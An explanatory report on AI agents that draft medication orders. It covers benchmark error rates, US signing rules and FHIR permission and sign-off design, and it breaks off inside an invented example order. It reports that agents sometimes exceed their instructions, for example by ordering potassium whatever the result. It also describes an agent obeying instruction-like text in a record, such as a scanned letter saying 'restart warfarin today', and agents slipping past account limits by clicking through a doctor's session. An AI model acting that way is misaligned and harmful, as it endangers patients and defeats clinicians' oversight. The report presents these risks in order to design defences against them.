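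MIRA's medication results are more relevant to record changes. A board-certified physician reviewed its treatment of 56 patients without knowing whether each case came from MIRA or a doctor. The reviewer found no severe drug interactions, no doses unsuitable for the patient's kidneys, no conflicts with recorded allergies and no unsafe opioid prescriptions. MIRA duplicated a treatment in three patients. The reviewer considered those prescriptions clinically reasonable but thought the instructions should have been clearer. These results are good, but the sample is small enough that the review could have missed, by chance, a serious problem affecting 5% of patients.

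A separate check looked at each field of 468 prescriptions:

| Field | Prescriptions with an error |
|---|---|
| Route | 15 (3.2%) |
| Dose | 11 (2.4%) |
| Unit of the dose | 8 (1.7%) |
| Frequency | 4 (0.9%) |
| Treatment period | 2 (0.4%) |
| Unit of the treatment period | 1 (0.2%) |
| Written instructions | 1 (0.2%) |

Each field looks accurate on its own, but a prescription needs all of them to be right. There were 42 errors in total, which affected between 3% of the prescriptions (if the errors overlapped as much as possible) and 9% (if each fell on a different prescription).

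MIRA also compiled lists of the drugs that patients took at home. Almost everything it listed was correct, but it left out about one drug in twenty.

The cases were cleaner than real ones because two physicians had reviewed 600 and removed 26 that lacked essential information. The language model behind MIRA may also have seen the Boston records in training, since researchers can apply for access to them, although Ferber and colleagues think this is unlikely. But the model was already outdated when the study appeared, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, so a newer one might do better. Ferber and colleagues expect hospitals to start with narrower jobs, such as compiling home medication lists or suggesting orders, and to have a physician review the results.

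### Orders drafted from a recorded visit

Nobody independent of the vendors appears to have published a study of how accurately their products draft orders in real visits, even though these are the agents that write to records that American clinics are most likely to encounter today.

The benchmark results can't fill this gap because MedAgentBench tasks state the conditions in full and often supply the code for the drug or test. *MedAgentBench v2* describes these instructions as often overly explicit. Software that works from a conversation has to infer what the doctor leaves unsaid and judge whether she has decided to order a test or is still thinking aloud.

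A useful study would ask doctors to state what they intend before they see the software's draft, then compare the two. It would count the orders that the software missed or invented, and report separately on details that the software filled in from earlier orders or default settings. The share of drafts that doctors sign is a poor substitute for this comparison because doctors can sign drafts that are wrong.

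### Typical errors

Agents sometimes choose the right treatment but fail to order it. Chen and colleagues at Actava found that the model they built Cura 1T from often identified the intended action but sent an entry with a missing field or a wrong code, which the record software rejected. A rejection can delay care, but it makes the failure visible.

In the most common failure of this type in PhysicianBench, the agent wrote the correct action in its note but never created the order. This failure is harder to notice because a colleague who reads the note may assume that the patient is getting the drug.

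An order with the wrong unit, route or frequency can look complete. Software can reject a code that doesn't exist, but "once daily" and "four times daily" are both valid entries. Finding the wrong one requires checking the order against the drug and the patient.

An agent can create duplicate orders by adding a new order without ending the old one, and it can also fail to clear up existing duplicates. One new task in *MedAgentBench v2* was to find duplicate heparin orders and cancel the older one. The agent didn't recognize that it could cancel an order by sending an entry for the same drug with the status "cancelled". In another task, it had to stop every drug that could disturb the patient's heart rhythm. It cancelled one order for ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug, but missed a second that named the drug only in free text.

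Agents can also act on an outdated value, either because they mistake an old result for the latest one or because a new result arrives after they have drafted the order. Sometimes they never retrieve the relevant result. To save computing costs, Chen and colleagues capped each search in *MedAgentBench v2* at 200 entries, and they suspect that some of the agent's errors came from data it hadn't retrieved.

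Agents also repeatedly do more than their instructions call for. In the potassium task, the agent sometimes ordered the follow-up blood test even when the patient's level was normal. It had treated the test as a separate request, and Chen and colleagues admit that a person might have read the wording the same way. In some earlier attempts, it ordered potassium regardless of the result. That is a more serious error than an unneeded blood test because unneeded potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm.

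These tests provide almost no information about wrong-patient errors, which researchers have studied closely in human ordering. MedAgentBench gives the agent the patient's identification number. Each PhysicianBench task loads only one patient's record, so the agent can't open another patient's chart by mistake. The results also don't show how often an agent picks the right patient but the wrong encounter, for example by attaching an order to last month's clinic visit instead of the current hospital stay, where the ward team might never see it.

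### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time. To raise the dose of a blood pressure drug, it might have to:

1. find the patient
2. open the current visit
3. read the medication list
4. find the latest blood pressure
5. check kidney function
6. check allergies
7. work out the new dose
8. end the old order
9. create the new one
10. record the change in the note

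If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about an 82% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake. Over 27 steps, the average number of calls in PhysicianBench, that chance falls to 58%. To have a 90% chance of completing 27 steps without a mistake, the agent would need to get each one right 99.6% of the time.

Real agents' results don't match this arithmetic exactly. Agents can fix some mistakes by trying again when the software rejects an entry, but one mistake can also cause others. In PhysicianBench, most of the two leading models' documentation failures followed from an earlier failure in the same task.

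Errors also add up across a patient's orders. The patients in MIRA's medication check had about eight prescriptions each. If 3% to 9% of prescriptions contained an error and the errors were spread evenly, between a quarter and a half of the patients would have had at least one prescription with an error. A doctor signing the orders for one of those patients might have to find a single wrong field among nearly sixty.

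### What the tests leave out

Some newer benchmarks come closer to real records, which contain contradictions, gaps and old text copied forward. *HealthAgentBench* (2026), which includes results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, has tasks in which agents must find errors in a set of eight tables with more than 800,000 rows. It describes such exhaustive searching as a major challenge for current agents. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) compares agents that receive the relevant evidence with agents that must find it themselves. None of its ten models came close to a perfect score on any task, even when given the evidence.

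In tests, nobody else changes the records while the agent works, either. Each PhysicianBench task starts from a fresh copy that only the agent uses. On a ward, a nurse may enter a new allergy or another doctor may stop a drug while the agent is preparing its order.

Overall success rates don't measure how much harm an error could do. The *MedAgentBench v2* agent failed one task because it reported missing data with a single "-1" where the scoring program expected two. The scoring treated this the same as leaving a patient on a drug that the agent should have stopped. Chen and colleagues write that agents need more than 95% accuracy to be safe in practice, but such a threshold means little unless it accounts for the kinds of error in the remaining 5%.

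None of the results above measures how often an agent mistakes text in a record for an instruction and makes a change that nobody requested.

PhysicianBench also tests agents working alone, and Liu and colleagues leave collaboration between agents and physicians to future work. Where a hospital requires sign-off, the error rates in these tests therefore better indicate how many errors reviewers would have to catch than how many would reach patients.

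## Who is allowed to authorise an order under existing rules?

In the United States, an AI agent may prepare an order, but no general rule allows it to sign one. Most rules on who may sign date from when only people could prescribe, so they refer to a "practitioner" or a "person" and don't mention AI. Newer rules on AI deal mainly with how clinicians review AI's work and whether the software counts as a medical device.

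### Prescriptions

The basic federal rule is in the U.S. Code's *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products*, which lawyers cite as 21 U.S.C. 353(b). It lets a pharmacy dispense a prescription drug in three situations:

- A practitioner "licensed by law to administer such drug" has written a prescription.
- That practitioner has given the prescription orally, and the pharmacist promptly writes it down and files it.
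- The prescriber has authorised a refill, either in the original prescription or in a later oral order.

If a pharmacy dispenses a prescription drug without a prescription from a licensed practitioner, federal law treats the drug as misbranded, even if it was the right one for the patient. Pharmacies therefore have their own reason to care whether a licensed practitioner has authorised an order that an agent prepared.

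Section 353(b) leaves it to licensing law, mostly at state level, to define who counts as a practitioner, and it doesn't mention AI. States license people to prescribe, such as doctors, dentists and many nurse practitioners, although Utah is testing a narrow exception under temporary waivers.

It is less clear what would happen if a state licensed software to prescribe. On a literal reading, federal law requires only that the prescriber be licensed, so the state's decision would be enough. But section 353(b) also describes prescription drugs as unsafe except under a practitioner's supervision, and for some drugs it refers to "professional supervision". That language fits a person who follows the patient's treatment much better than a program.

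The wording on refills in section 353(b) determines when an agent that handles renewals needs a new decision from the prescriber. Suppose a doctor prescribes metformin with three refills. An agent that asks the pharmacy for the second refill is using permission the doctor has already given. Once the refills run out, the prescriber must authorise any further supply, even though the request may look the same to the patient.

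### Hospital orders and notes

Hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, must meet federal conditions. The 2020 edition of these conditions requires a practitioner to document and sign each drug order (Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, 2020). State law and hospital policy must both allow that practitioner to write orders, and the practitioner must be responsible for the patient's care. The main exception is flu and pneumococcal vaccines, which staff may give under a physician-approved policy after checking that the vaccine is safe for the patient.

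A licence alone is therefore not enough. A hospital couldn't hire a doctor just to sign an agent's drafts for patients she doesn't help care for. Because hospital policy is one of the tests, a hospital can also be stricter than the state, for instance by letting only certain specialists sign AI-drafted orders for chemotherapy.

A companion rule on medical records, also from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (2020), applies to every entry in the record, not just those about drugs. Each entry must carry a date and time, and "the person responsible for providing or evaluating the service" must authenticate it, which means confirming the entry as their own. The practitioner who gave an order, or another practitioner responsible for the patient, must authenticate it promptly.

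The rule also covers allergies and diagnoses, which often take effect without a signature. If an agent adds a penicillin allergy and no clinician ever confirms it, no one is responsible for the entry. But the rule doesn't require confirmation before the entry takes effect. A hospital could let the agent add the allergy at noon and have a nurse confirm it at four, and a doctor may already have chosen a different antibiotic because of it in between.

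Older Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services instructions for hospital inspectors require each author to authenticate an entry by taking "a specific action" to verify that it is theirs, or that they are responsible for it, and that it is accurate. Software that automatically signs an agent's note if the doctor hasn't objected within two days would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

Doctors can also give orders aloud, and a nurse may act on a spoken order before the doctor signs it. Under the Medicare conditions, hospitals should use spoken orders infrequently, and only "persons" whom hospital policy authorises may accept them. If a hospital wanted an agent to activate an order as soon as it heard a doctor say "give her 20 milligrams", before she signed it, the hospital would have to argue that software is a person for this purpose, and nothing in the conditions supports that.

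### Controlled substances

The strictest signing rules apply to opioids and other drugs that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) controls because people may misuse them. To prescribe them, a doctor must have a DEA registration or work under a hospital's. The federal rules for sending these prescriptions electronically, in the eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions* (2010), were still in force in August 2026.

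Under the rules, the prescriber "or his agent" may enter the data for a prescription, but only the prescriber may sign it. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf, such as a nurse or clinic assistant. The rules don't mention AI, so calling software an "agent" gives it no special standing. This makes little practical difference to drafting, because the prescriber has to review every field no matter who or what filled it in.

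To sign, the prescriber opens a list of prescriptions for one patient. The screen shows the patient's name, the drug, its strength and form, the quantity, the directions and any refills. The prescriber marks each prescription as ready. While those details are still on the screen, along with a warning that the next step is a legal signature, the prescriber proves their identity with two of three things:

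- something only they know, such as a password
- something they are, such as a fingerprint
- something they have, a separate device that the rules call a hard token

Prescribers must keep sole possession of their signing token and may not share their password, so a hospital can't speed up a slow signing queue by giving an agent a doctor's credentials. It also can't give the agent its own signing account, because the software must link every account with the registrant's role to a DEA registration number, and two people must approve any change to who may sign.

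Several smaller provisions would also limit what an agent could do before and after the doctor signs. If it changed the dose after the doctor had marked the prescription as ready, she would have to review it again. A change after the signature cancels the prescription. The doctor may use one two-factor check for several prescriptions only if they are for the same patient and she has marked each one separately, so an inbox that let her approve an agent's opioid renewals for thirty patients with a single click would break the rules.

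The rules also require the software to keep a log that nobody can alter, recording who created, changed and signed each prescription, and to send each prescriber a monthly list of the controlled drugs issued in their name. A prescriber who finds a prescription on the list that they didn't sign has one business day to report it to the DEA.

These rules don't cover most drugs, including the lisinopril and apixaban in the earlier examples. The rules make it very likely that the right person signed with the right details on the screen, but they can't establish that she read those details.

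### An agent compared with a scribe

Many American doctors work with a scribe, who sits in on visits and types the notes and orders. The rules for scribes are the closest existing model for an agent that drafts orders. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals and clinics, once defined scribes as unlicensed staff and barred them from entering orders. It relaxed these rules in 2018, after reviewing the literature and visiting two organisations that used scribes in different ways.

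The Joint Commission's *Documentation Assistance Provided By Scribes* now allows any scribe to enter orders at the direction of a physician or other licensed practitioner. Scribes who lack the authority to submit an order should leave it pending until certified or licensed staff have verified it. The Joint Commission last reviewed the guidance on 17 November 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It defines a scribe as a person and doesn't mention AI.

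Most of its expectations have some equivalent for software, but the match is uneven.

| What the guidance expects of a scribe | How an agent compares |
|---|---|
| Enters orders at a practitioner's direction | Similar when it writes down a spoken decision, but not when it picks a dose or drug that nobody mentioned |
| Has a separate log-in, if the organisation's policy follows the guidance | Possible, and it lets staff tell the agent's entries from the doctor's |
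| Has training in medical terms, privacy law and how to pend orders | No equivalent qualification, so the hospital has to rely on tests |
| Has a job description and periodic assessments | Permission settings can limit what it does, but the hospital must retest it when the vendor changes the model |
| Preferably repeats an order back, above all for a new drug | It could read the draft aloud before the visit ends |
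| Leaves orders pending if not authorised to submit them | The same |

The comparison is weakest in the first row. A scribe who hears "let's start a statin" and doesn't know which one will ask. An agent may instead fill in the doctor's usual choice, a recommendation that goes beyond what the guidance lets a scribe do. The doctor can still adopt it by signing, but she then has to check the agent's choice of statin as well as its transcription.

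The guidance also has a gap that matters more for agents than for people. It allows "certified or licensed personnel" to activate a pending order, and that group includes more than doctors. In a clinic where state law permits it, a medical assistant might submit an order that a scribe has typed. That is fairly safe if the doctor dictated the order a minute earlier. If an agent proposed the order and an assistant activated it, the doctor might never have considered it. In a hospital, the Medicare conditions would still require a responsible practitioner's signature, but they don't apply to the many clinics that are not part of a hospital.

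The Joint Commission identified potential safety problems with human scribes, including scribes using the physician's log-in and physicians failing to verify scribes' entries. Giving an AI agent its own account would solve the log-in problem, but physicians could still fail to verify the agent's entries.

### Texas requires review but doesn't say when

Texas is one of the few places with a statute on AI in health records. *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since 1 September 2025, allows a health care practitioner to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations, on three conditions. The practitioner must stay within the limits of their licence, no other law may forbid the use, and the practitioner must review all records created with AI in line with Texas Medical Board standards. The practitioner must also tell patients about the AI.

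Senator Lois Kolkhorst's original bill, *S.B. No. 1188*, was stricter. It would have required a practitioner to check the accuracy of all information from an AI "before entering the information in the patient's electronic health record". It also covered AI used for "diagnostic or other purposes". A House amendment, published by the Texas Legislature, added the reference to the Medical Board's standards. The final law omits the words "before entering" and "or other purposes".

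Both changes matter for agents. The enacted text doesn't by itself prevent an agent from writing to the record before a doctor reviews the entry, although the Medical Board's standards could. It's unclear whether the law covers software that only transcribes a doctor's decisions, since that is hardly a diagnostic purpose. The law more clearly applies once the software suggests a drug or fills in a dose.

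The Texas law does not authorise AI to prescribe. It defines a practitioner as an "individual" whom the state has licensed or otherwise authorised, and it regulates how that individual uses AI. The state attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each negligent violation and up to $25,000 for each knowing one. A practitioner with three or more violations can lose their licence.

### When the FDA treats the software as a medical device

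The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device, so the maker may need FDA clearance before selling it. In 2016 Congress exempted certain software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the current limits of that exemption. The agency issued it on 29 January to replace a version published three weeks earlier. The guidance isn't binding, but it describes how the FDA intends to apply the law.

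To be exempt, software has to meet four criteria, which the regulatory consultancy Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) sets out in its transcript of the document:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health care professional or gives them recommendations.
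4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The first criterion can exclude an agent because of the data it uses. A single laboratory blood sugar result counts as medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern. Software that calculates an insulin dose from those readings is therefore a device, even if a doctor approves every dose.

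Under the third criterion, the FDA accepts recommendations but not "directives". It has relaxed this distinction, and says it won't enforce the device rules merely because software offers only one option, if that is the only clinically appropriate one. Its examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic for the clinician to consider, and software that drafts a treatment plan, possibly with medications, for the clinician to review, revise and finalise. A pended order for one drug looks much like these examples, provided the clinician can change it as easily as sign it.

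The fourth criterion is the most important for agents that draft orders. When an agent proposes halving a patient's antibiotic dose, the draft might show the patient's latest kidney result, its date and the guideline the agent applied. The doctor can then work through the reasoning and reach her own answer. If the draft shows only the drug and the new dose, she has to trust the agent or start again from the chart. The criterion concerns what the maker intends the software to enable, so an exempt product doesn't become a device because a doctor signs without looking at the reasons.

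In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software for urgent decisions as failing the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency now considers urgency under the fourth criterion instead, because a clinician in a hurry may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA will also consider how automated the software is, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. A complete order that needs only a click is more automated than a paragraph of advice, but how much weight the FDA would give that difference is uncertain.

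Law firms disagree about how much the new guidance has settled. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* welcomes clearer and more predictable boundaries. Covington's lawyers think the FDA's approach to urgent decisions is essentially unchanged, and point out that the agency still hasn't said which decisions count as time-critical. The analysis in the National Law Review warns that "time-critical" could cover many health care settings. The more cautious reading seems safer for agents in emergency departments and intensive care, but the disagreement hardly matters for a routine change to a blood pressure tablet.

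Covington also notes that the guidance does not address AI. The four criteria apply equally to a language model and a simple dosing calculator, but the basis of a recommendation is much harder to show when a model produced it. The reasons a model writes afterwards may not be what led to its answer.

The guidance determines whether the FDA regulates the software, not who may sign an order. Removing the signature could still affect whether the FDA regulates a product, because the exemption is for software that makes recommendations to a health care professional who can review them. An agent that issues orders on its own makes no recommendation to a professional, so its maker could hardly rely on the exemption.

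### A bill to let AI prescribe

U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), introduced in the House on 7 January 2025 as H.R. 238, proposes amending section 353(b) so that the "practitioner licensed by law" who prescribes a drug could be an AI. According to the text in AGORA's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), a state statute would have to authorise the AI to prescribe the drug in question, and the FDA would have to approve, clear or authorise the AI itself.

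The bill has made little progress. PolicySoup's legislation tracker, *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), still listed it with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in late July 2026. An earlier bill with the same operative wording, recorded in AGORA's *Healthy Technology Act of 2023* (2023), never became law.

The bill's official title says it would "clarify" that AI can qualify as a practitioner. That word is only weak evidence that section 353(b) already allows for licensed software, because the bill hasn't passed and its sponsors evidently thought an amendment was necessary.

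Even if the bill passed, a registered prescriber would still have to sign for opioids using two-factor authentication, because the bill would not amend the controlled-substance rules. It would not change the Medicare conditions for hospital orders either. The bill's requirement for FDA authorisation would be a further obstacle, because many companies now keep their order-drafting tools outside device regulation by ensuring that a clinician can review every recommendation. Those tools would have to go through FDA authorisation before they could prescribe.

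### Europe and Britain

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also calls for them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with less scrutiny than it deserves.

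The human oversight that Article 14 requires depends on the system's risks, autonomy and setting. A person doesn't have to approve every output, so approving each order would be one of several ways to comply. Each country's law, not Article 14, determines who may prescribe.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The later date probably applies to software that recommends drugs or doses, because the EU generally treats such software as a medical device.

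In England, the most specific document is NHS England's April 2025 guidance on AI scribes. NHS England expects clinicians to review and approve the software's output before anyone acts on it. It also considers software that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation likely to be a medical device, so even a product that only drafts notes may need to be registered as one. The guidance mainly covers notes and letters, which fits the note-drafting tool that Oracle released in Britain. It doesn't answer the questions about dosing and prescribing authority that an agent drafting prescriptions would raise.

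## How does the ordering clinician's sign-off work, step by step?

An order that an agent drafts should go through seven steps before anyone can carry it out:

1. The agent submits the order from an account that can create drafts but can't activate them.
2. The record stores the order as a draft.
3. Software checks it against the patient's allergies, other drugs and the usual dose limits.
4. The record notifies the clinician responsible for the patient.
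5. The clinician compares the draft with the current order and looks at the evidence for the change.
6. The clinician signs, edits or rejects the draft.
7. The record activates exactly what the clinician signed and logs what happened.

Public technical standards cover most of these steps. They define what programs can send to a health record and how the record can respond, but a hospital or its vendor still has to combine these parts into a working approval process. Epic's and Oracle's own agents may use internal connections that work differently.

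### The agent's account

Outside software connects to a record with an access token, a temporary digital pass. Each token carries scopes, which are permissions for specific actions on specific kinds of data. *App Launch*, a specification from HL7, which also publishes the FHIR standard, divides these permissions into create, read, update, delete and search. FHIR calls a medication order a MedicationRequest, so the scope "patient/MedicationRequest.rs" lets a program read and search one patient's medication orders. Changing the ending to "crs" lets it create orders as well.

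An agent that drafts orders needs those three permissions but not permission to delete or update. Deleting is rarely appropriate in a medical record, and update permission is risky because it could let the agent turn a draft into an active order.

Some software groups the permissions more coarsely. *SMART Scopes*, from the record-software company Medplum, lists a scope for creating and updating entries of every type. On a newer page, Medplum uses "write" as shorthand for create, update and delete. A hospital that grants an agent "write" access on such a system lets it do much more than draft.

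Even a narrow scope that lets an agent create draft orders also lets it create active ones, because both are the same type of entry. HL7 gives a similar example of an app that only needs to add blood pressure readings but also gets permission to add other observations. HL7 allows narrower scopes, such as access to laboratory results only, but it has not decided which ones every record system must support.

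The record system therefore needs its own rule to accept an order from the agent's account only if the order is a draft. HL7 leaves such rules to each system, which can refuse a request even when the scope allows it.

The agent's limits also depend on whose permissions it uses. If a doctor gives it full access under her own account, it can use that connection to do anything she can do, which may include activating orders. If the agent has a separate account, the hospital can set tighter limits. HL7 has a type of scope for programs that run with no user present, and an agent that prepares renewals overnight would probably need one.

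When a doctor starts the agent from an open chart, the records system can restrict the agent to that patient and identify the current visit. The agent then can't write to another patient's record, though this doesn't help if the doctor has opened the wrong chart.

### Why the agent's instructions can't replace this limit

A developer could instead write in the agent's instructions that it must never activate an order. This is quick to set up, and the agent might comply nearly every time. But language models sometimes fail to follow instructions, as when the agent in the *MedAgentBench v2* tests ordered potassium for patients who didn't need it. After an update, the model can also interpret the same instructions differently. And the agent may act on text in the record, such as a scanned letter with the line "restart warfarin today", as if its user had asked.

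If the agent tries to create an active order, the permission check makes the record return an error and no order is created, however the model interprets anything. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, also argue for limiting agents to predefined actions and requiring explicit approval for those that could do serious harm. In one of their hypothetical examples, an agent that monitors patients on warfarin may send alerts but needs a person's consent before changing a dose. Their paper is an opinion piece and doesn't test whether this works.

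Permissions in the record can block every active order from the agent, but they don't check whether a drafted dose, such as 25 mg, is right for a particular patient.

The limit also has to cover every route into the record. Some agents can operate a program by clicking through its screens. If an agent does this in a doctor's open session, its clicks count as the doctor's, and the limits on the agent's own account don't apply. Dhar, Singh and Manikonda (2026), in *From Single Chatbots to Governed Agent Ecosystems*, propose that hospital agents work only through controlled connection points, with a log of every request. All three work for a software vendor, but closing the other routes is sensible whatever product a hospital buys.

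### What vendors let outside software write

For years, outside software could read much more of a record than it could change. Peter L. (2020) raised the problem in *A way to feed medications back to EMR?*, a post on a forum for FHIR developers. He wanted doctors to be able to choose a medication change in his app without retyping it as an order. Other developers replied that American work on the standard had started with reading because it was easier, and that writing would follow in stages.

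Cerner, a vendor that Oracle later bought, already accepted medication statements from outside software. A statement records that a patient takes a drug, but it isn't an order, so it wouldn't have solved the problem. Another developer suggested an app that would edit draft orders inside the record for the doctor to review and sign, which is close to what agents now do.

Companies that sell agents still can't assume that every hospital's record system will accept drafts from outside. HL7's *US Core SMART Scopes*, part of the American version of the standard, starts with read and search access and advises developers to request only the access they need. Each hospital's settings can restrict access further, as with the Epic plugin for ChatGPT.

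### Storing the order as a draft

FHIR uses two fields to show whether anyone may act on a medication order. The first, status, shows the order's stage. HL7's *MedicationRequest Status Codes* (2023) lists nine values for this field, and five of them matter most for sign-off.

| Status | Meaning | Use in sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Nobody may act on the order yet | The agent's order is waiting for checks or a signature |
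| Active | Staff may carry out the order | The clinician has signed |
| Cancelled | Someone withdrew the order before the patient received any dose | The clinician rejects the draft |
| Stopped | Treatment ends permanently before the patient has had every dose | A clinician later ends an order that was right when she signed it |
| Entered in error | The order should never have been in the record | Someone finds a wrong patient or dose after signature |

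HL7 tells developers not to use "stopped" for an order that was wrong from the start. If staff use it anyway, an agent's order for the wrong patient will look like an ordinary change of treatment, and the hospital will undercount the agent's mistakes. Even when an order is marked "entered in error", the patient may already have taken some of the tablets.

The second field, intent, shows how much authority an entry carries. Under HL7's *MedicationRequest Intent Codes* (2023), a proposal is a suggestion from a person or a program and doesn't authorise anyone to act. A plan expresses an intention but doesn't authorise others to act, whereas an order does. Software has to read both fields, because an entry can have the status "active" and the intent "proposal", and a pharmacy system that checked only the status might treat a suggestion as an order.

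A record could store an agent's work in two ways. It could save an order with draft status that becomes active when the clinician signs, which fits the queues of pended orders that hospitals already have. Or it could save a proposal and create a separate order linked to it when the clinician signs. The second method keeps the agent's version intact beside the signed one, so anyone can see what the clinician changed. With the first method, a hospital has to keep old versions of the order to get the same information.

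### Automatic checks

Many record systems have built-in alerts for allergies, interactions and doses. They can also call outside checking services through a standard called CDS (clinical decision support) Hooks. HL7's *order-select* describes a check that runs as soon as a clinician picks a drug, when the dose and other details may still be missing. HL7's *Order Sign* describes a later check that runs when the clinician is ready to sign and the order has all its details but is still a draft.

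Both checks are useful for an agent's orders. The early check can find an obvious problem, such as a conflict with a recorded allergy, before a doctor spends time on the draft. The later check covers the doctor's edits and can use newer test results.

The checking service replies with cards, which are short messages for the clinician. HL7's *CDS Hooks* limits each card's summary to 140 characters and gives the card one of three levels of urgency. A card can also suggest a change, such as a lower dose, which the clinician can accept with a click.

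If the service has no advice, it sends an empty list. If it couldn't get the data it needed, it should send an error. The record has to treat these two replies differently, or an unchecked draft will look the same as one that passed.

CDS Hooks also allows changes that bypass the clinician. In version 2.0, HL7 added "system actions", which a service can send along with its cards. The record system can apply or ignore them without user intervention. A hospital that wants a signature on every AI-drafted order should turn this function off for medication changes, including those from an agent that acts as a checking service.

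### Reaching the right clinician

Cards appear only in response to something a clinician does, such as opening a chart. If an agent finds an abnormal result overnight, it has to send a message to someone's inbox or task list, and the record system needs a rule for choosing the recipient. The doctor who first prescribed the drug may have moved to another hospital. Because Medicare requires the signature of a practitioner responsible for the patient's care, the rule for inpatients should start with whoever is looking after the patient now.

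At night or during holidays, the draft may go to a covering doctor who has never met the patient. She may not know that he stopped a similar drug last year because it made him dizzy. Besides the usual evidence, she needs to know how soon someone has to decide and what could happen if the draft waits. A small change to a blood pressure drug can usually wait for the regular doctor, but an antibiotic for a spreading infection can't. The record software could sort the queue by the priority field in FHIR orders, which ranges from "routine" to "stat" (immediately).

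The covering doctor also needs a way to pass a draft to a colleague. If she can only sign or reject it, she may approve something she would rather leave to someone else, or reject a change the patient needs. For a renewal that can't wait, she could shorten a 90-day supply to a week and leave the rest to the regular doctor.

HL7's system for reporting a clinician's response has a similar gap. It can report that she accepted or overrode a suggestion, but it sends nothing if she ignores it. The hospital can add its own override reasons, such as "left for regular doctor". Without such a reason, the agent's developers may count an override made out of caution as evidence that the draft was wrong.

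### What the clinician sees

For a dose change, the clinician should see the current and proposed orders side by side, with the differences highlighted. The record software has to compute these differences, because a CDS Hooks service that suggests a change to an existing entry sends the entire new version, not just the changed fields.

Approving a change based on an outdated order can undo a colleague's work. Suppose the agent reads an order for a seven-day course of antibiotics and drafts a higher dose. Another doctor then extends the course to ten days. If the clinician approves the draft and the record system replaces the whole order with the agent's version, the dose goes up but the course goes back to seven days. The record system should reject any change based on an outdated version of an order.

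The evidence should appear with the draft, including the date of each result. For the lisinopril example, this means the recent blood pressure readings and the latest kidney and potassium results. HL7 allows record systems to hide a card's details behind a link when the matter isn't urgent, so a doctor could otherwise sign without opening the evidence. It also helps to mark any details that the agent took from default settings or earlier orders.

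### Signing, editing and rejecting

If the clinician edits a draft, the record system has to rerun its checks, because a new dose may cause a problem that the old one didn't. If she rejects the draft, she should be able to give a reason, so that the agent's mistakes, such as a wrong dose, can be distinguished from other rejections, such as a patient declining the drug.

Some changes need several actions. Raising lisinopril from 10 mg to 20 mg means ending one order and creating another, and if only the second action succeeds, the patient could receive 30 mg. CDS Hooks lets a service group such actions into one suggestion, which the clinician accepts as a whole. HL7 recommends that the record system should process the group as a single transaction, so either every action takes effect or none does.

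When the clinician signs, the record must activate the version she saw. It can check this by calculating a short code, called a hash, from every field of the order on her screen, then repeating the calculation on the order it is about to activate. If the two codes differ, it does not activate the order. Without a check like this, an agent could revise a draft while the clinician was reading it, and her signature would activate an order she had never seen.

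### What the audit trail must hold

FHIR has two kinds of entry for reconstructing a change. A Provenance entry describes how a version of an order or note was produced. HL7's *Resource Provenance* has fields for who or what took part, on whose behalf, what information they used, and any digital signature. An AuditEvent entry logs an event as it happens, even if a program only reads something.

The program that makes a change prepares the Provenance entry, while the system that receives the change often creates the AuditEvent. An agent's own software may therefore have written its Provenance entry, so the hospital also needs the record system's log to check it. For example, the log could show that the agent searched the patient's whole history, while the Provenance entry listed only the results recorded as used.

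A sample provenance entry in HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide still in development, names an AI system as author and a practitioner as verifier. According to the guide's *Use Cases*, a hospital that later discovers a fault in a model can search these entries to find everything the model produced. The guide also has a simpler label that marks data as AI-made but doesn't identify the model. The guide makes provenance entries optional, so a hospital that wants to trace a faulty model's work has to require them itself.

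In one of the guide's examples, the record keeps the final report of a visit but not the AI's temporary analysis, which the doctor had read before writing it. This keeps clutter out of the chart. For a medication order, though, a hospital should keep what the clinician saw when she signed, even if it stores this outside the chart. A complete audit trail for an AI-drafted order would contain:

- the agent's name and model version, and the account it used
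- the exact draft, and when the agent created it
- the results and other entries the agent used, with their dates and versions
- the checks that ran, what they found, and any that failed to run
- which clinician the record notified, and when
- what the screen showed at signature
- the clinician's decision, any edits, and her reason for rejecting a draft
- the order that the record activated

The audit trail should also include rejected and expired drafts, because a hospital that keeps only signed orders can't calculate how often its clinicians reject the agent's drafts.

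### A potassium result that arrives before the signature

In this invented example, a 68-year-old man with heart failure has a clinic appointment on Tuesday. That morning, an agent reviews his record and drafts an order for spironolactone, a heart failure drug that can raise potassium. Too much potassium can cause a dangerous heart rhythm, so this clinic's rule is not to start the drug if potassium is above 5.0 mmol/L. His last result was 4.6 mmol/L.

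The fields below come from HL7's *Resource MedicationRequest*, which describes a version of the order format called R4.

| Field | What the draft contains |
|---|---|
| Status | Draft |
| Intent | Order |
| Category | Outpatient |
| Priority | Routine |
| Patient | The man's record number |
| Encounter | Tuesday's heart failure clinic |
| Medication | Spironolactone 25 mg tablets |
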